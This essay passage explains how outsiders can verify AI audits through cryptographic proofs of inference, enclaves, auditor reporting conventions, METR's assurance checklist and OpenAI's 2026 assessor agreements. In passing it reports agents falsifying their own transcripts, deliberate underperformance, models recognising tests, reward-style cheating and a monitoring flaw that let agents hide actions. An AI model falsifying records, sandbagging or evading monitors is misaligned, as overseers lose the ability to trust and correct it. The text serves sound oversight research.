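Cryptographic proofs don't require anybody to trust a chip. The developer first commits to its weights by publishing their hash. When the model answers a prompt, the developer produces a proof of inference. If W stands for the secret weights, h for the published hash, x for the prompt and y for the answer, the proof establishes that the developer has some W for which:

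hash(W) = h and model(W, x) = y

The checker sees h, x, y and the proof. In a zero-knowledge proof, these reveal nothing about W beyond the truth of the claim.

To make such a proof, software turns the model's calculation into a long list of simple equations and combines them into polynomials, which are expressions such as 3z² + 5z + 1. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so if a false calculation gives the wrong polynomial, a check at one random point will almost certainly expose it. With a degree of ten million and 2¹²⁸ points to choose from, the chance of missing the error is below one in 10³¹. A checker can therefore verify millions of steps without repeating them. Real systems add further measures, including random masking that hides the weights.

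South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied this to whole evaluations in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that doesn't require the prover and verifier to exchange messages back and forth. The developer proves that its model produced each answer in a benchmark and publishes the proofs together. A customer who later receives a suspicious answer can challenge the developer to prove that the same weights produced it. The developer can answer customers immediately and make the proofs afterwards, so the service doesn't slow down.

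In 2024 the method was far too slow for useful language models. Among South and colleagues' examples, a simple regression took 0.1 seconds to prove, but a single token from nanoGPT, a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters, took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes. Proving that token also required a 219-gigabyte file called a proving key. Proving a 500-token answer one token at a time would have taken 16 days. Checking the proof of a token took only 2.7 seconds.

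### The largest language models proved by 2026

Proofs have since become much faster. *Sable* (2026) compares several systems by proving time per parameter and token. The times per token below are converted from those figures.

| System | Model | Proving time per token | Are the weights hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion | About 0.4 seconds | Yes |
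| *Sable* | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | About 0.015–0.024 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | A much larger mixture of experts | About 0.056 seconds for every 100 billion active parameters | Yes |

A mixture of experts uses only some of its weights, called the active parameters, for each token. FlashProve's model is probably the largest language model for which anyone has proved a complete calculation while keeping the weights secret.

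*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) produced a proof for Llama 2 70B by sealing a record of the run and then proving only a sample of the model's layers. Sampling is good at catching a wholesale switch to another model but weak against a small change. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers, so if the developer falsified one and proved eight chosen at random, it would escape detection 90% of the time. The sample also has to be unpredictable, but the paper's proofs derived it from the sealed record rather than from an outside source of random numbers. A developer could therefore reseal slightly different records until the sample missed the layers it had falsified. The 70B result comes from a single run.

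The fastest methods have other drawbacks. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for zkLLM to prove a run of Llama 2 7B. The paper's own protocol sealed the record of a run in under 6 milliseconds, but its proofs cover only a path through the model and disclose the weights along that path.

These speeds also depend on GPUs and specialised software. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving a run of GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, with only 16 tokens of context took an average of 526 seconds on an ordinary processor.

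In April 2026, Bicakci still called proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters computationally prohibitive. The figures for *Sable* and FlashProve suggest that such proofs are now feasible for some audits. If the payment agent had 32 billion parameters, a system as fast as *Sable* would need roughly 17 to 27 hours to prove four million tokens. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the same speed on long transcripts, although part of the work grows with the length of the text. *Sable* also doesn't yet hide the weights, and FlashProve's figure is for only 1,024 tokens of context, much less than a long agent run needs.

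Proofs also work best with whole numbers, while models normally calculate with rounded decimals. zkLLM approximates some of the model's functions, and South and colleagues round the values. The proof then applies to a slightly altered model, just as the enclave prototype used a quantized version. *Sable* avoids this problem by fixing every rounding step in advance, but the model customers get would have to round in the same way.

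### Which distortions each method rules out

The entries below assume that the hardware and cryptography work as intended. The entries on zero-knowledge proofs also assume that the developer receives the scenarios in order to run them.

| Possible distortion | Enclave with attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| The developer ran other weights than it named | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| It edited the answers | Ruled out | Ruled out |
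| It dropped unfavourable runs | Ruled out if the agreed code must report every scenario | Ruled out if the developer must prove an answer to every scenario |
| It added a filter or an instruction | Ruled out only if the measurement covers everything around the model | Ruled out only if the proof covers these parts too |
| It ran the test privately beforehand | Ruled out for new scenarios that only the enclave can decrypt | Remains |
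| It picked the best of several checkpoints | Remains if it could test them on similar scenarios | Remains unless it committed to the weights before seeing the scenarios |
| Customers get a different model | Remains unless the live service also supplies attestations | Remains unless the developer also proves customers' answers |
| The scenarios are poor | Remains | Remains |
| The agent had too little time, tooling or effort | Remains, though the auditor can set the limits in its code | Remains |
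| The agent recognises the test | Remains | Remains |

A proof establishes only that a model with the claimed result exists. A developer could still choose the best of several checkpoints or random seeds and publish a valid proof of its result. So the auditor still needs the precautions in the run protocol: the developer's commitment to the weights before the auditor releases the scenarios, and a seed for each serial number.

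An enclave is better at preventing rehearsals because it can hide the scenarios from the developer. That protection ends once somebody publishes the scenarios or reuses them in an ordinary test. An enclave also can't stop a developer from guessing what a payment audit will contain and training the agent on similar emails.

Neither method can detect a model that underperforms on purpose. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that secure chips could plausibly verify that nobody had trained a model to do this, but describes this as very difficult without exposing details of the training.

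### Agents that need tools and networks

A set of prompts is the easiest kind of test to prove, because each answer depends only on the model and the prompt. Tests of agents are harder, because an agent acts, gets a reply from a tool and acts again. A complete proof would have to show that every answer came in the right order and that the tools worked correctly. South and colleagues describe this problem for a test in which a model writes a computer program. It is simple in principle to prove that the model wrote the program, but much harder to prove that the program ran correctly while keeping it secret.

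Enclaves suit agents better because enclaves can run ordinary software. The payment audit is a fairly good candidate because its mailbox and bank are simulations that could run inside the enclave with no outside connection. The developer would also have to put its harness and filters in the enclave, or the audit would cover only part of the product. In the Attestable Audits design, each customer's session starts with an empty memory, so an agent that normally remembers last month's invoices might behave differently.

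The auditor should make sure that the agent can't write its own record. An enclave would sign a transcript even if the agent had falsified it, as some agents did in the Hugging Face incident. The software that logs the agent's actions should therefore run outside the agent's sandbox.

Tests that need real websites are harder to attest. The enclave can record what it sent and received, but it can't prove that a website treated the agent as it would treat a customer's agent. A developer that controls one of the outside services could use it to tell the agent that it is being tested. Any connection could also let the agent or the test code leak secrets, so the developer will want to restrict the traffic, which may make the test less realistic. In these tests, the auditor could attest the model and the harness, but would still need to watch the network and later test the product through a customer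 account.

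## Reporting the findings and their limits

After these checks, the auditor of the payment agent still has to write a few sentences for the customer to rely on. The customer probably won't read the transcripts and may not read past the summary, so it has to show which parts of the conclusion the auditor checked and which depend on the developer's word.

### Observed, asserted and assumed

Suppose the developer returns all 200 scored transcripts and the auditor finds three failures, so the agent just meets the customer's condition. Some statements in the auditor's conclusion would be much better supported than others.

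| Statement | Basis | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent paid without approval in 3 of the 200 transcripts | Observed by the auditor | A second reader |
| The transcripts are complete and nobody edited them | Asserted by the developer | Reruns, job logs |
| Customers get the version that the developer tested | Asserted by the developer | Comparison with the public product |
| The scenarios resemble the frauds that customers will face | Assumed by the auditor | Reports of real frauds |
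| The agent didn't behave better because it suspected a test | Assumed by the auditor | Written reasoning, paired scenarios |

Readers can hold whoever made an assertion responsible if it turns out to be false, but only the auditor has vouched for an assumption, perhaps without noticing. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators should make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, such as that the developer has thought of all the serious threats, that the test tasks are good stand-ins for real ones, and that the testers drew out the model's full abilities. They think many such assumptions can't be justified well at present. An auditor should still list them so that readers can discount the weak ones.

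The report should also state how far its conclusion applies. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a finding should specify the version and components tested, the permitted and excluded uses, the tools and data involved, who makes the final decisions, and what the evaluator left out. The finding shouldn't carry over to a new version or another customer's workflow without a fresh review. The payment auditor's finding would cover one version of the agent and one kind of fraud, in a company where a human approves changed accounts.

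### What financial auditors do

Financial auditors have long reported on companies that keep their own books, and their standards offer some useful conventions.

Reasonable assurance is a high but not absolute level of confidence. The auditor gathers enough evidence to state a positive opinion, for example that the accounts give a fair picture in all important respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does much less, often mainly asking questions and comparing figures, and reports only that nothing came to its attention to suggest that the accounts are wrong. Readers can easily read too much into this conclusion, because an auditor who barely looked could truthfully report the same thing. It is informative only when accompanied by a list of what the auditor did.

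The payment auditor can be very confident about its count of three failures. But it can probably offer at most limited assurance that the agent behaves this way when customers use it, unless the auditor also tests the product independently.

A written representation is a signed statement from the company's managers, for example that they have given the auditor all the relevant records. The International Standards on Auditing require auditors to obtain such statements but don't treat them as sufficient evidence on their own. They are useful because a named person has to think about the question and take responsibility for the answer. A developer's representation should be specific enough to be clearly true or false, such as "nobody at the company ran any of the 200 scenarios except in the numbered runs." A statement like "We followed the protocol" can be interpreted too loosely.

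A financial auditor faces a scope limitation when it can't get evidence it needs. If the gap could affect one important part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts "except for" that part. If the gap could undermine the accounts as a whole, the auditor disclaims an opinion, meaning it declines to give one. It normally has to do this if managers won't confirm that they have handed over all the relevant records. Likewise, the payment auditor could qualify its conclusion if the developer withheld the job logs. If the developer wouldn't say which checkpoint it ran, the auditor should offer no conclusion about the product, though it could still describe the transcripts.

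The comparison with financial auditing is limited. Company law often gives financial auditors a right to the records, and many companies must have an audit, whereas an AI developer may choose not to invite back an auditor who disclaims an opinion.

### METR's assurance checklist

METR applied a similar idea in August 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. It gave the company a new "assurance checklist", and according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. METR repeated the exercise that November for a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and published a summary of OpenAI's answers beside the assumptions they supported.

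METR assessed whether OpenAI's next six months of development could produce AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, or that can survive independently of humans. It ran its own tests through an API and estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. A deliberately aggressive extrapolation put the horizon at 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR considered even 20 hours too short for either danger. But this reasoning would fail if the model had been underperforming, or if OpenAI knew how to get much better performance from it.

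| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI asserted, in summary |
|---|---|
| Training had not given the model a reason to hide information or mislead the tests | It had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, or directly trained the model to disguise misaligned reasoning |
| The model was not suddenly much better at underperforming on purpose or tampering | The measured abilities fitted the growth in training compute, and there was no particular reason to think the reasoning was harder to monitor |
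| OpenAI's own evidence agreed with METR's | It knew of nothing that directly contradicted the core results, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence, safety or security at OpenAI | It did not rely on the model for critical safety work, and kept some human oversight of security-critical functions |
| The assumptions behind the extrapolation were reasonable | It had shared confidential information about them |

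METR states that it assumed these answers were true and did not verify them. In its own checks, it found no evidence of deliberate underperformance in the model's reasoning. Counting the model's cheating as success raised the time horizon to 3 hours 50 minutes, and leaving out seven faulty tasks raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes, but neither change would have altered the conclusion.

This format is good because readers can see which conclusion fails if an assertion proves false. For example, if OpenAI had withheld a much better harness, the time horizon estimate would be too low, but the statement about human oversight could still be true.

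The answers are weaker than they first appear. "Directly contradicted" leaves out evidence that merely casts doubt, and "drastically" leaves out techniques that help a moderate amount. The last row records that OpenAI told METR something but gives readers no assertion to examine. These are METR's summaries, so the originals may have been more precise. METR's Lucas Sato disclosed in an online comment that METR had redacted some details and the specific language of the checklist from the GPT-5 report. Sato wrote that none of the redactions affected the conclusions. Readers can't check that, and the value of a representation depends largely on its exact wording.

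### A poor and a sound conclusion

This is a poor conclusion for the payment audit with three failures:

> In an independent audit, the payment agent resisted fraud in 98.5% of cases, which confirms that it is safe for customers to use.

The arithmetic is right, since 197 of 200 is 98.5%. But calling the audit "independent" obscures that the developer ran the tests. "Resisted fraud" may be false for runs in which the agent never read the email. Readers could take "cases" to mean real customers' invoices. No set of 200 invented emails can confirm that a product is safe.

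For a sound version, suppose that one other run crashed and the auditor replaced it, as the protocol allows. The auditor also reran 50 of the scenarios on the developer's machine, and the agent failed in two of them.

> We wrote 200 scenarios in which a supplier asks for payment to a new bank account. The developer ran them on its own machines and returned 200 full transcripts. Under a scoring rule we fixed beforehand, the agent paid without human approval in three, which meets the customer's limit of three failures. One further run crashed and we replaced it, as agreed. If we had counted it as a failure, the agent would have exceeded the limit. The developer states that it ran each numbered scenario once, that it edited nothing, and that customers get the version and settings listed in the annex. We could check this only in part. In 50 reruns that we started ourselves, the agent failed twice,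 which is compatible with the returned transcripts but also with a true failure rate of about 5%. If the developer's statements are true, the results are consistent with a failure rate between 0.3% and 4.3% on scenarios like these, so they do not establish that the rate is below 2%. We have not yet tested the agent through a customer account, and our conclusion does not cover other frauds, later versions or different settings.

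The customer may dislike the length, but each sentence could affect its decision. The sentence about the crash shows how narrowly the agent passed. The range from 0.3% to 4.3% is a 95% interval that accounts for chance but not dishonesty. Fifty reruns would probably miss seven edited transcripts, so the auditor has to describe that risk in words.

The auditor could reasonably publish a shorter summary, as long as it keeps the count, the fact that the developer ran the tests, and the main unverified statement.

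### Who decides what readers see

Careful wording is of little use if the developer can block publication of the findings. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the review was only to check for confidential material, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone. But METR also told readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that nobody should treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Other auditors could reuse that disclosure almost word for word.

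METR got better terms for its Frontier Risk Report, also from 2026. The four participating companies could block the release of their own non-public information, but not the public report itself. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response. It still says the exercise wasn't designed to provide robust accountability, and it is unusually frank about why.

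One limit is that companies had the right to withdraw silently, which has the same effect as dropping a bad run. If a company saw that its results were poor and left, the remaining companies would look better than the industry as a whole, and readers couldn't tell. The design allowed this, though nothing suggests that it happened.

METR also disclosed redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some supporting details were removed without a note. METR stands by its conclusions, but its need for good relations with the companies also affected smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is ordinary editing, and it biases a report only if equally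 weak flattering claims stay in.

Reporting terms can also get worse from one assessment to the next. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI to test its monitoring of internal agents, separately from the Hugging Face investigation. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and this time the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. The public did learn of serious flaws, but readers of the summary can't tell how much was left out.

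Politicians have begun to ask about such restrictions. In September 2026, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter asking OpenAI whether it had restricted METR's and Redwood's access to information in the Hugging Face case.

Besides the conditions on independence, the signatories of AI Evaluator Forum's open letter ask for narrower nondisclosure agreements and a time limit on redactions, which companies could make only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. They want evaluators to be able to speak directly to the company's board and to publish their disagreements with one another. They also ask for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues even if the findings are unwelcome.

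Charnock and colleagues propose that each report include a statement on whether the redactions affect its conclusions, and that the developer say publicly which recommendations it will adopt. Neither proposal deals fully with silent withdrawal. The simplest remedy is for the auditor and developer to announce the audit before the first run, so that people know to ask why if no report appears.

### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

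On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (which studies and tests AI systems) and Goodfire (which studies the insides of models). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's reasons for the agreements. The company said that public reports from independent assessors can give people a clearer view of how companies manage AI risks, and that giving assessors access may uncover failures it hadn't anticipated. OpenAI also said the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact that several AI companies signed in September.

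The newsletter thezvi, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | OpenAI may redact confidential evidence; findings from staff conversations need support |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not given | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement |
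| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027 | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Not given | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish |

Apollo's terms deal most directly with evidence that the assessor can't verify. Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI provides a formal attestation, which here means a statement by the company, not a signed measurement from a chip. If OpenAI declines to provide one, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

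A fair argument for this rule is that an engineer may misremember or know only part of the story, while readers can later hold the company to a formal statement. But the rule can also keep evidence out, whereas a written representation in financial auditing adds to the evidence. Suppose an engineer tells the payment auditor over lunch that the team ran the scenarios twice. To report this under Apollo's terms, the auditor would need job logs that prove it or a statement from the developer admitting it. With neither, it could report only that the developer had declined to attest to something.

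The redaction rule allows OpenAI to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. That promise will be hard to enforce, because a serious flaw in a safeguard is usually also a security secret. Apollo Research can describe how redactions affect its conclusions. It calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents them as an essential part of the agreement. They are probably the most valuable part for readers, who can deal with missing information much better if they know where it is missing.

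Critics object mainly that OpenAI promised more. In September, Altman pledged "employee-like access" for independent evaluators. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Von Arx is concerned because employees help outsiders find their own blind spots. This help matters because outsiders can request only what they know exists, as the Facebook election studies showed.

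UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses the employees, though Apollo can suggest candidates, and that OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. It argues that an investigation isn't truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what is investigated.

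Mowshowitz also quotes three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. The researchers' dispute with OpenAI is a reason for some caution about their account, but their complaint matches the published terms. Mowshowitz's own objection, perhaps the most important one for judging the company, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

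OpenAI replied to NPR that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that there is a process for turning what they learn informally into company statements. OpenAI has a point that some company has to go first, and no law required it to invite anyone.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026) reports that Apollo has since complained that OpenAI narrowed the pilot. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI treated it as covering "one part of one model's training". If that is accurate, Apollo may have to disclaim an opinion on some of the claims it set out to assess. Such a report would be unsatisfying, but more useful than a confident conclusion based on too little evidence.

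### What the law requires

None of the main laws clearly settles who must run the tests. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest. Appendix 3.5 of its safety and security chapter, which Charnock and colleagues quote, requires companies that sign to ensure that qualified "independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", with exceptions, for instance when a company has searched early enough and still found no suitable evaluator. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the AI Act.

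"Conduct" most naturally means that the outsiders do the testing. A developer could argue that an auditor who writes the scenarios and scores the transcripts is conducting the evaluation, even if the developer's engineers start the runs. That would be a generous interpretation, so a cautious developer would let the auditor query the model directly.

The European Commission can also evaluate a general-purpose model under Article 92 of the AI Act, either when the information it has requested from the developer is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could impose such fines from August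 2026. An auditor with a voluntary contract has no comparable power. But the Commission's power is for checking compliance and investigating serious risks, so the payment agent's customer can't use it to get a routine second opinion.

In the United States, Illinois has gone furthest. Its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to hire a third party each year for "an independent audit of compliance" with the relevant section of the law. The audits start in 2028, according to Kalkar and colleagues, who describe them as audits for catastrophic risk assessments. The quoted wording is narrower, since an auditor can check that a company did what its published framework promised without running any tests. If the framework promised only tests by the company's own staff, the auditor would presumably check that the staff ran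 them.

Other American measures mostly concern who may call themselves an evaluator. California passed SB 813 in September 2026 to officially designate independent verification organisations, but it doesn't require developers to use one. A companion bill, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut is piloting a scheme with up to five verification organisations. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require licensed bodies to assess large developers every six months.

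### Questions for any audit report

A customer, journalist or regulator can ask these questions whether an outsider or the developer wrote the report. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes disclosure principles for developers, outside evaluators and government agencies alike.

1. What exactly does the report conclude, and for which version, settings and uses?

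2. Who ran the tests? If the developer did, did the auditor watch or repeat any runs?

3. Did the auditor fix the scenarios, the scoring rule and the treatment of crashes before seeing any results, and can it prove this?

4. How many runs did the developer start, and what happened to those that aren't in the results?

5. Which statements come from the developer? Look for a named signatory and the full wording, and be wary of words such as "directly" or "significant" that leave room for exceptions.

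6. What would remain of the conclusion if one of those statements were false?

7. Who scored the transcripts, and did they see the full records or only summaries?

8. Would the verdict change if the auditor counted the disputed runs differently?

9. Has anyone else measured the same thing? Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark they examined. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the groups.

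10. What could the developer delete or block, and was the auditor free to tell readers about it? Could either side have ended the audit without anyone knowing?

11. What does the auditor need from the developer? Money isn't the only possibility. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR accepts no payment for this work but does accept access and free use of models. It also marks which evaluations were partnerships and which had no company involvement, a distinction that every auditor could publish.

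12. Has the developer changed the product since, and if it claims to have fixed a problem, who checked?
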